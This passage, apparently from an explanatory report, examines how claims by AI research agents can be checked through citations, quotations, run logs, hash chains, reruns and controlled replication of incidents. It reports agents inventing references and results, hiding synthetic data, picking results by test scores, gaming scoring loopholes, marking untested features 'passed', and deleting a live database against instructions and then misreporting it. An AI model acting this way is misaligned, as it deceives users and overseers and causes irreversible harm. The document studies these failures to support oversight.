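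Suppose the law taxes income after deductions, but the authority's formula uses income before deductions. A person who earns 25,000 euros and has 3,000 in deductions owes 1,000 + 0.20 × 12,000 = 3,400. The validator would reject that figure and accept 4,000 with a valid proof. Someone who knows tax law could find the mistake by reading the formula or working out a few cases by hand, but not by checking the proof.

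## Citations as evidence in written reports

Unlike tax calculations, most questions people ask a research agent can't be answered with a formula. *Deep research* agents search the web, read what they find and write a long report. Their evidence for a sentence is a citation to a source, ideally to a specific passage. Anyone can check the sentence against the source, but a single report can contain more than a hundred citations, so a program has to do most of the checking.

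### Five questions about one citation

Suppose an agent writes in a report on city transport, "Electric buses cut nitrogen dioxide along the city's bus routes by 23% in 2024." It cites the city's annual air-quality report and quotes this passage: "Average nitrogen dioxide at our twelve roadside monitors was 23% lower in 2024 than in 2023." The example is invented. A full check has to answer five questions:

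| Question | Answer for the bus sentence |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes. The link opens the report on the city's website. |
| Does it contain the cited passage? | Yes. A text search finds it on page 14. |
| Does the passage support the whole sentence? | No. It gives a fall of 23% at twelve monitors, but nothing about buses or where the monitors stand. |
| Is the source reliable? | Probably, for the measurements. Less so for the effect of the buses, because the city paid for them and would like to show that they worked. |
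| Did the agent draw the claim from the source? | No. Its log shows that it wrote the sentence from memory and looked for a source afterwards. |

A reader who clicks the link and sees the right number may well accept that the new buses caused the fall. But a windier year or a new limit on lorries could have caused it too. The agent could fix the sentence by reporting only what the monitors measured. To keep the claim about buses, it would need other evidence, such as a comparison with similar streets that didn't get the new buses.

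### How a program checks a report

The program first splits the report into *atomic claims*, each of which can be true or false by itself. The bus sentence contains three: nitrogen dioxide along the bus routes fell in 2024, the fall was 23%, and the electric buses caused it. A checker that judges the sentence as a whole may see that the number matches the source and overlook that the source doesn't support the causal claim.

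The program also has to match citations to claims. The parser described in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026), a study of medical answers, applies a citation only to the nearest claim. If a paragraph has three claims and one citation at the end, all three can count as cited under the first method, but only the last does under the second.

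Next, the program fetches each source and tests whether it supports the claim. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) rejects a claim if it can't retrieve the source. It compares exact values mechanically and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model. That model receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the rest of the report can't influence its output.

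As in Pramana, some claims are neither verified nor rejected. The instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) classify a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it. The city's report doesn't mention buses, so the verdict on the claim about them is "insufficient".

Two figures then summarize the citations in a report:

precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

coverage = claims with support / all claims that need it

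Suppose a report has 10 claims that need support and 12 citations. Two claims have no citation. Another two have 3 citations between them, none of which supports its claim. The remaining 6 claims have the other 9 citations, all of which support their claims. Precision is 9/12 = 75% and coverage is 6/10 = 60%.

An agent can raise precision or coverage without finding new evidence. If it deletes the 3 bad citations, precision rises to 100% and coverage stays at 60%. If it also deletes the 4 unsupported claims, coverage rises to 100%, but the report may have lost true claims.

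Published figures also depend on how strict the judge is. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) counts a citation as relevant if it supports some of the statement's key points. The bus citation would probably pass, because the source contains the 23% figure.

The judge is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared their automatic checker with people on 50 sentences from research reports, and the checker chose the same label as the people for 76% of them. There were six labels, so some of the disagreements may have been only about the type of error. Even so, when the judge is this unreliable, a gap of a few points between two systems is weak evidence that one is better.

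### How often citations fail

In December 2025, the AI Agent Team at the phone maker OPPO published *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* The paper introduced FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items, and DEFT, a classification of failures into 14 types. The team derived the failure types from about 1,000 reports, using language models to propose categories and human experts to refine them.

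The most common type of failure was invented content that looks professional, such as methods or references with no basis in fact. It accounted for 18.95% of the failures, which is not the share of claims that were invented. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a report that gave an investment fund's annual return over 20 years as exactly 30.2%, although no such figure is public. Another report listed 24 references, all described as verified by the system, but several of the links were dead.

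OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the best citation accuracy in the FINDER test, at about 66%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research reached 57% and Perplexity's system 5%. Gemini ranked first for overall report quality, but OPPO's team scored quality against reference reports that the same Gemini system had written. Newer systems have since replaced most of these 2025 systems.

Some citation failures are easy to prevent. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten older models and agents had cited. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't work. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had never saved a copy of the page. By that measure, 3% to 13% of all links had probably never existed, though the archive may have missed some real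 pages.

Rao and colleagues then gave three more recent models a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, which a gate outside the agent would have removed.

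By May 2026, broken links were no longer the main problem. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each link worked, the page was on topic, and the page supported the facts in the claim. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
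| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A missing fact counts as a failure in the last column, so that column doesn't show how many claims were false. It also can't be compared directly with the FINDER results, because the questions and the judge were different. But someone who checked only the first two columns would have missed most of the problems.

More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

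The study by Hirsch and colleagues fits that explanation. They traced errors through three open-source systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that summarized all the documents from one search made mistakes in 62%. The main agent, which assembles the text, introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Only about 31% of those were hallucinations, sentences that the main agent's inputs did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing citation or a sentence that relied on uncited notes. Giving the main agent original excerpts instead of other agents' notes, and telling it to avoid uncited information, raised coverage by 5%.

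### Requiring a verbatim quotation

A stricter rule requires the agent to quote the passage it relies on. A program can then search the source for the quotation without using a model's judgment, and a reader can compare the claim with the quotation without opening the source.

The search has to allow for differences in formatting. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals appeared word for word in the source text. Some of the rest failed to match for harmless reasons. About 246,000 came from parts of the database that the search did not cover, and quotation marks inside a passage could prevent a match because the database stored them differently. The rule in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and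 quotation marks, but still requires one unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters.

Agents now quote sources accurately, but their quotations often don't support the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and quote the guideline for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For the best models, the share of fully supported claims was 72% to 78%. For example, a quotation might show that a guideline recommends a drug but omit the starting dose that the claim also states.

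Most of those claims were correct. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A gate that rejected every claim with an incomplete quotation would therefore have rejected many correct findings. It would be better to send such claims back for another passage.

Numbers need a further rule, because an agent can quote two figures accurately and still compare them wrongly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* requires every numerical comparison to list each input with its quoted value and its period, and the periods must match. The paper's rules blocked 6% to 15% of proposed findings, most often because of the period. They would stop an agent from comparing one city's pollution in 2023 with another's in 2024 and attributing the difference to buses.

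### Conclusions that no single passage contains

People usually ask for a research report to get a conclusion drawn from many sources, which no single passage can prove. Each citation may be accurate even though the conclusion goes further than the sources allow. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

In their example, a report concludes that generating images from discrete tokens looks more promising than building on the Stable Diffusion models. The report cites a paper on Emu3, a token-based model that beat SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, when people compared the images. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automatic test. A checker that looked only for support would find the human comparison and miss the lower score.

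Singha Roy and colleagues search each cited document twice, once for evidence that supports the conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model groups the results by topic and scores the conclusion for smoothing, from 1 (none) to 5. They treat conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

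Language models did the searching and the scoring, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the differences between systems are large. The cause is less clear. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and they think reading the full documents would help. But Luna was also one of the two systems that smoothed least. The method also searches only the documents that the report cites, so an agent that never found the contrary study, or left it out, would score better than one that cited it and played it down.

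### Wrong sources and copied ones

A report can have perfect precision and coverage and still be false throughout if its sources are wrong. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability. Reliability is harder to automate than the other checks because it depends on how the source got its information. A gate can at least favor originals over copies, as auditors do. For the bus sentence, that means citing the monitors' data rather than a newspaper article about the data.

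People often ask for several sources in case one is wrong. Suppose three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if two of them copied the third, all three will be wrong 10% of the time.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. They then showed language models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report of each, and 71% when it saw three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, a larger model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Telling these two models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted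 none of the claims when told the same thing.

Removing the copies first was the better defense. When Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of false claims it accepted fell from roughly 60% to 9%, though it also accepted slightly fewer true claims. A detector that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten. A second method, which looks for new names of people and places in the later article, caught most of the rewrites. Neither method can detect when outlets agree on a false story and write it up separately.

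Some shared origins are less obvious than a reprint. Researchers may publish several papers about one clinical trial, each with different text and results. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, tells reviewers in its handbook to link such papers and treat them as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that language models can give these papers too much weight even when the models recognize that they come from the same trial.

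*Super Research* (2026) proposes a simpler warning sign, the share of a report's citations that go to a single source. A high share reveals a report that only summarizes one document. This measure would miss a report that cites twelve newspapers if they all took their story from the same city press release about buses.

### Citations attached afterwards

A cited document can support a claim even if the agent didn't use it to write the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that contains the word. If that document names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same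 as a faithful one. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiments were unfaithful in this way.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with small open models. They had a model answer a question from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of an unrelated television episode, although the article was still among the five passages.

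The base model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test probably misses some unfaithful citations, since a citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful.

For a single claim, it may not matter whether the agent found its source before or after writing the claim. A passage that fully supports a sentence does so however the agent found it, like the crash file in the image-viewer example. The order matters more when the claim depends on weighing sources against each other, because an agent that writes its conclusion first will search for sources that agree and may stop at the first one. Even if every quotation is accurate, the reader has no reason to think the agent considered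 the other side.

### Auditing a report claim by claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should design research agents for this kind of checking from the start. It calls an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with much less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, a record that links each claim to its evidence, and the cited sources.

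In one case, The AI Scientist, an agent that runs experiments and writes papers, tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and its paper still claimed improved efficiency. The reviewers who noticed had to spend hours reading code and logs to work out what had happened.

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures:

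| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Cited claim–source pairs in which the source supports the claim / all cited pairs |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses / all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify one claim |

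Provenance soundness is essentially citation precision. Provenance coverage is easier to satisfy than the coverage defined earlier, because it requires a path to a source but doesn't require the source to support the claim. The other two measures are new. Contradiction transparency would penalize a report that smooths over contradictions, and audit effort counts the reader's time.

In one illustration, an agent draws three claims from four sources about whether access to retrieved documents makes a language model more accurate. One claim is that models with this access are the preferred choice for *all* factual tasks. A report that omits how it combined the sources scores 33% for provenance coverage, 25% for soundness and 0% for contradiction transparency. A version that shows each step scores 100% on all three. These scores illustrate the measures but are not evidence that a real system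 would improve as much.

Contradiction transparency is the hardest to calculate, because someone has to find every conflict among the sources. With 40 sources, there are 780 pairs to compare. The measure also covers only the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent could score well by never looking for studies that disagree.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need for checkable evidence, because readers need to know which source supports which claim even when a report is correct. They defend the resources that detailed records require by arguing that checking a report by hand can take more resources than producing it. Whether the records save enough time depends on the audit effort, which they suggest estimating automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim. This count could mislead, since a claim with one step and one source may still rest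 on a 300-page document. At ten minutes per claim, a report with 60 claims takes ten hours to verify. Exact quotations would reduce the total to one hour if they cut the time per claim to one minute, but only timing people at work would show whether they do.

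## Run records and repetition as evidence of what an agent did

Some claims are about events, such as an agent's statement that "I ran the experiment and accuracy was 91%" or an auditor's statement that a tested model deceived its user. No outside source can confirm either claim, so the evidence has to be a record of what happened or a repetition that gives the same result.

Reviewers had to read The AI Scientist's code and logs to discover that its efficiency claim was false. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested that system's successor, The AI Scientist v2, and another open-source system, Agent Laboratory. Both systems take a research task, write and run the code, and produce a finished paper.

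### What two research agents left out of their papers

Luo and colleagues invented a task that no model could have seen online. Each item is a row of colored shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The agents had to develop a program that predicts whether the rule accepts a given row.

To detect agents that look at the test answers during training, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly disagrees with the flipped labels, so it should score at most about 80% or 70%. A much higher score means something went wrong.

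Neither system peeked, but the test showed that both sometimes failed to use the full dataset they had received. Of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one and made up a synthetic dataset in another, and neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or synthetic data in 5 of 20 runs, sometimes without disclosure. Reported accuracy was 100% in three of those five runs.

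According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah said in a later talk that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The preprint's account of the synthetic data is milder. Agent Laboratory's log gives faster training or prototyping as the reason for using it. The scores may be real measurements, but readers would assume they came from the dataset in the task.

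Another test concerned the choice of which result to report. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, and an internal scoring function picks the most promising one. Researchers normally make such choices on separate *validation* data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five versions from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on all their results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A function that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same version. The researchers recorded 200 choices per system with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones:

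| System | Version chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore tend to pick whatever did well on the test data. The experiment measured this tendency under artificial conditions, so it doesn't show how many of the systems' papers contain an inflated result.

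The remaining tests found careless choices but no clear attempt to look good. When Agent Laboratory had to choose among 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 did favor easy datasets when it could see the best previous scores. The easiest of five levels made up 47% of its choices when it could see those scores and 18% when it could not. In all 20 runs that listed one particular measure of accuracy before another equally valid one, Agent Laboratory reported only the first, even when the second would have looked better.

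These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. In a 2026 test with newer models, agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors reviewed the results and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* quotes one reviewer, who thought the results were clearly the product of "post hoc choices". Two papers are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

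### Why the best of ten runs misleads

Suppose a method's accuracy averages 88%, and luck, such as the random values it starts from, moves each run's score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run has about a 6.7% chance of reaching 91%. The chance that the best of n runs reaches it is

1 − (1 − 0.067)ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Average score of the best run | Chance that the best run reaches 91% |
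|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 7% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 29% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 75% |

After ten runs, an agent has about an even chance of having at least one score of 91% or higher to report. The statement "I ran the experiment and accuracy was 91%" can then be literally true even though the method has not improved.

One run can prove that a program crashes, but an accuracy figure is a claim about what usually happens, so repeating an agent's best run may not help to check it. Programs usually generate their random values from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed produces the same values. If the agent's best run scored 91%, a checker that reruns the code with the same seed will get 91% again. The checker has to use new seeds to find that the method usually scores about 88%.

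A finished paper looks the same whether the agent ran the experiment once or ten times, and so does an accurate log of the winning run. A reader needs a list of all the runs, including those that failed or that the agent stopped early, and some reason to believe the list is complete.

If a plan written in advance calls for ten seeds and the paper reports one, a reader can tell that nine results are missing. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) is a study of automated decision-making in which AI agents wrote much of the code. The researchers registered every experiment before opening its seeds. They tested each analysis script on positive controls, which should produce an effect, and negative controls, which should not. A program also checked every reported number against the logged results. The checks caught two errors, including a draft in which an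 agent had shortened the manuscript without saying so.

### What logs and code add to a paper

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the extra records help an auditor. They assembled 200 research projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project.

The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the rate expected by chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. It caught 67% of the papers that reported only favorable results when it had the logs and code, up from 32% without them.

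The auditor also flagged 30% of the projects that did not have the fault. If a tenth of all papers had a given fault, only about 22% of the papers it flagged would have it. An auditor like this can help decide which papers to examine first, but it is too unreliable to reject papers by itself. The test may also differ from real cases because the researchers planted some of the faults and edited the logs to match. Anyone who controls an ordinary log can change it in the same way.

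A log can also show that a result was less independent than it sounds. If an agent says it has replicated a published finding, the log may show that it downloaded the paper first. Under the judging rules in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent gets no credit for an independent finding if the answer was in something it had already read.

### Running the code again

An experiment can run without errors and still lead to a paper with false claims. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a test of The AI Scientist by Beel and colleagues, in which four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. Rerunning the code should expose any number it never produced.

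A much larger experiment let AI agents check each other's research this way. From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories let agents do computational research on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing scientific papers. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Times Higher Education reported 936 agents and 936 studies over twelve weeks. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, each manuscript came with code, original data and instructions for repeating the work.

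When the agents judged manuscripts by their text alone, they often overlooked errors in the experimental code and claimed too much from experiments that had found no effect. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers, and the reviewers reran experiments on the original data. The study's co-authors, quoted in Times Higher Education, concluded that running code and data "caught flaws missed by text-only AI review".

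Soha reports that when important criticisms from reviewers led to a check of the code and data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. The wording does not make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', so either about half of the papers checked had a wrong main conclusion or about half of the criticisms were wrong. Either way, reviewing only the text had been unreliable in these cases, though they were not a random sample of the 936 studies.

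Agents' papers from the same project scored well without such a check. Two AI judges compared 202 of them with similar human papers, without knowing which were which. The agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigor and the human papers 7.00, according to a Russian report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Times Higher Education describes the judges' ratings of novelty and significance as text-based. If the ratings of rigor were too, they may mostly reflect how rigorous the papers sound.

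The study has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only research that a computer can carry out. The claim that the agents worked independently relies on the laboratories' own reports of how much their staff intervened.

A rerun can also succeed when a claim about the work is false. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 collections of code and data made by research agents and found that 28 contained at least one conflict between the claims and the code. Ten used substantially different methods from those described, and seven let test answers leak into training. In eight collections with conflicts, the reported numbers could still be reproduced. If a program trains on the test answers, for example, every rerun gives the same inflated accuracy. Someone has to compare the code with the paper's description to find the problem.

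### Records that an agent cannot rewrite

Some events can't be rerun, such as a conversation with a real customer or a change to a live website. The record is then the only evidence, and its value depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate questions in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of records protected against tampering.

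The first safeguard is to have the environment write the log. A small program outside the agent's control starts each experiment and saves the command, the code version, the seed and the output. The agent can read this log but not write to it. If the logging program works, a reader knows that the recorded runs happened and produced the recorded outputs. To know that there were no other runs, the reader also has to know that the agent had no other way to run an experiment.

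The agent's own notes are still worth reading, since they can reveal some problems with little effort. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which research agents exploited loopholes in how a task was scored. In two of them, the agents stated the exploit in their reports before the human operator noticed it in the scores. An operator who relied only on the notes would have missed the other two.

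The second safeguard makes later changes visible. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a text. Any change to the text gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each entry also covers the previous hash. If H is the hash function and "+" joins two pieces of text, the third entry's hash is

h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3).

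If a log holds three runs, with scores of 87%, 91% and 86%, and someone deletes the first, the stored hash of the second no longer matches the log, because it was calculated partly from the first. *Soei* (2026), a system for recording the work of software agents, links its entries this way. Its prototype checked about 126,000 entries per second, so checking takes little time.

The chain alone can't stop someone who controls the whole log from tampering with it. That person can delete the first run and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last run and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Regularly sending the latest hash to someone else, such as the journal that will receive the paper, lets the recipient detect whether anyone has changed or removed an earlier entry. But the chain doesn't verify that an entry was true when the program wrote it.

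A digital signature on a log entry proves that someone with a particular secret key approved exactly that entry. The agent can't forge entries if the logging program holds the key, but if the agent holds it, the signature only confirms which agent made the claim. *AEP* (2026), a proposed communication protocol, relies on matching signed records from both agents in a contact, so neither can invent the contact alone, though two dishonest agents could invent it together.

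A bad experiment can still have a valid run record. Suppose an agent trains a program on the test answers and scores 99%. The environment's record of the run, with an intact chain and a valid signature, proves that this code produced that score, but the program may still do badly on new data. The record does make the mistake easier to find, because it preserves the code that caused it. AEP likewise separates verification from evaluation, with a ledger that stores and verifies the signed records and other parts of the system that use them to work out ratings of trust and quality.

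### Commitments to findings that are still secret

A hash can also show that a finding hasn't been changed between its discovery and its publication. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software, and it has to keep the details private while developers prepare a fix. According to its disclosure page (Anthropic, 2026), it publishes a hash of each finding's details in the meantime. Once it releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

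If the two match, Anthropic has not changed its account since it published the hash. A match doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, because a mistaken report can be hashed in the same way. It also doesn't prove the date listed beside the hash. Anthropic takes that date from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider who saved a copy of the list could prove that a hash existed by the day they made the copy.

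Commitments can be reported selectively, just as experiments can. Someone could publish the hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Readers can guard against this only if they can count the unrevealed commitments. Anthropic's list helps because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date and is marked as withdrawn.

### Finding the entry that matters

A complete log of a long session may be too long for anyone to read. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer start from an agent's conclusion and work backward to the files, commands and tests behind it. The prototype copies the session record of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without relying on Codex to report what it did. A fixed program turns the record into a list of messages, commands and results. A language model then groups these into steps and links them, for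 example by marking that a test checked a particular change.

In one case, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks, to find a route that visits a series of points in a given order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent reported a single passing run, but LEDGER's links let a reviewer see which test had covered the ordered visits and which had covered the safeguard.

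A model generates the links, so they can be incomplete or wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original record one click away and call the map an aid to review. They illustrate it with two sessions but don't measure whether the map helps reviewers find more errors or work faster.

A link may also show only what influenced an agent, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish from what supports its conclusion. If an agent wrongly remembers that a customer canceled an order, that memory may be why it sends a refund, but it doesn't justify the refund. A log can establish that the memory influenced the agent, but whether the refund was justified depends on whether the customer really canceled.

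### What a quotation from a transcript proves

The claim that a model deceived its user usually rests on a quotation from a transcript, the record of a conversation. Suppose a coding model tells its user, "All tests passed." If the transcript comes from the environment, the quotation proves that the model wrote those words. To show that the statement was false, an auditor also has to quote the test results. If two tests failed and the model had received the results before it wrote the sentence, lack of information can't explain the error. The model may still have misread the results, so an auditor needs to make a further judgment to call the statement deception.

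More and more of these auditors are language models. *RIDAR* (2026), a system that looks for misconduct by research agents, tells its auditor to judge each run by the purpose the agent stated when it began, rather than by the agent's later description. If an agent starts a run as a quick trial and presents it as the main experiment after it happens to score well, the earlier entry shows its original purpose. RIDAR also forbids the auditor to run the project's code. This keeps the auditor focused on what the agent did, but the auditor will miss errors that appear only when someone runs the code.

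A single quotation also can't show how common the behavior is. If a model makes a false statement like this in 0.5% of conversations, an auditor that runs 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Quoting only that statement misleads readers in the same way as reporting only the best of ten runs. The auditor should also report how many conversations it ran and how many contained a false statement.

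The quotation also cannot show what caused the behavior. An auditor might tell the model that it will be shut down if tests fail, and then quote its false statement as proof that threats lead to deception. If the model makes the statement in 6 of 20 conversations with the threat and 5 of 20 without it, every quotation is accurate, but there is little reason to think the threat caused the statement. The auditor needs a *control*, a set of conversations that are the same except that they leave out the threat.

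### Repeating an incident without its supposed cause

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, applied controls to agent failures reported in the news. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the user had told it to make no changes without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues built a system called ROGUE-AI to test such causal claims.

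AI agents first compare each report with the most detailed source they can find. Of 253 incident records, 76 needed a correction and 2 conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Other agents then build two offline copies of the situation. For Replit, both contain the same project and the same task, which is to fix a bug. In one copy, running the project's tests wipes the live database. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. An automatic check confirms that a reckless agent can cause the harm in the first copy but not in the control. Current models then attempt the task repeatedly in both. The effect of the suspected cause is

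effect = share of harmful sessions with the cause − share without it.

A program checks the database for harm after each session, because agents can misreport their actions, as Replit's agent did. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Another replication tested whether a sign-in saved in the browser had led an OpenAI agent to enter restricted parts of an Australian government health portal. The tested models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions with the saved sign-in and in none of the 30 control sessions. Across all the replications, five models from four companies repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

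ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications built from 96 incidents. That figure may include some weak cases, because the paper classes a replication as "not reproduced" only if no session with the suspected cause ended in harm. It uses a separate statistical test to judge whether the difference from the control is convincing. A failure to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it could not happen. If none of 15 sessions ends in harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence.

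The builders could also have made harm more likely than it was in the original incident. ROGUE-AI diagnoses failed replications, repairs them and runs them again, which gives each one several chances to succeed. To limit this risk, a model from another company reviews every build and rejects any that adds pressure or hints that the report doesn't contain. In one test, this review and the automatic checks together rejected all 8 faulty builds, but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

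Even a convincing difference shows only that the suspected cause can produce the harm in the models tested. The original agent may have used another model or received other instructions, and the company's private logs might contain evidence of a different cause.

Wang, Alam and colleagues also tested their proposed remedy against a control. After each tool output, they added a warning that named the danger and its consequence, for instance that the tests would delete the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extra text might have helped just by interrupting the agent, so the control was a note of the same length that didn't mention the danger. With that note, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions.

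## Letting a separate program decide what may be reported

In the ROGUE-AI tests, a warning that named the danger made agents less likely to cause harm, but an agent could still ignore it. An instruction to report only what has been checked has the same weakness, because the agent itself decides whether it has complied. A separate program can instead withhold any report that lacks the required checks.

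*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a test in which a user gives an agent false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents handled the request correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts without a gate, and in all 16 with a gate that looked up the facts in the database.

The gate also has to get the results itself. During development of the engineering system described in *Nidus* (2026), an agent submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested. A gate that only checked for a completed form would have accepted that evidence.

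### Fixing the requirements before the first check

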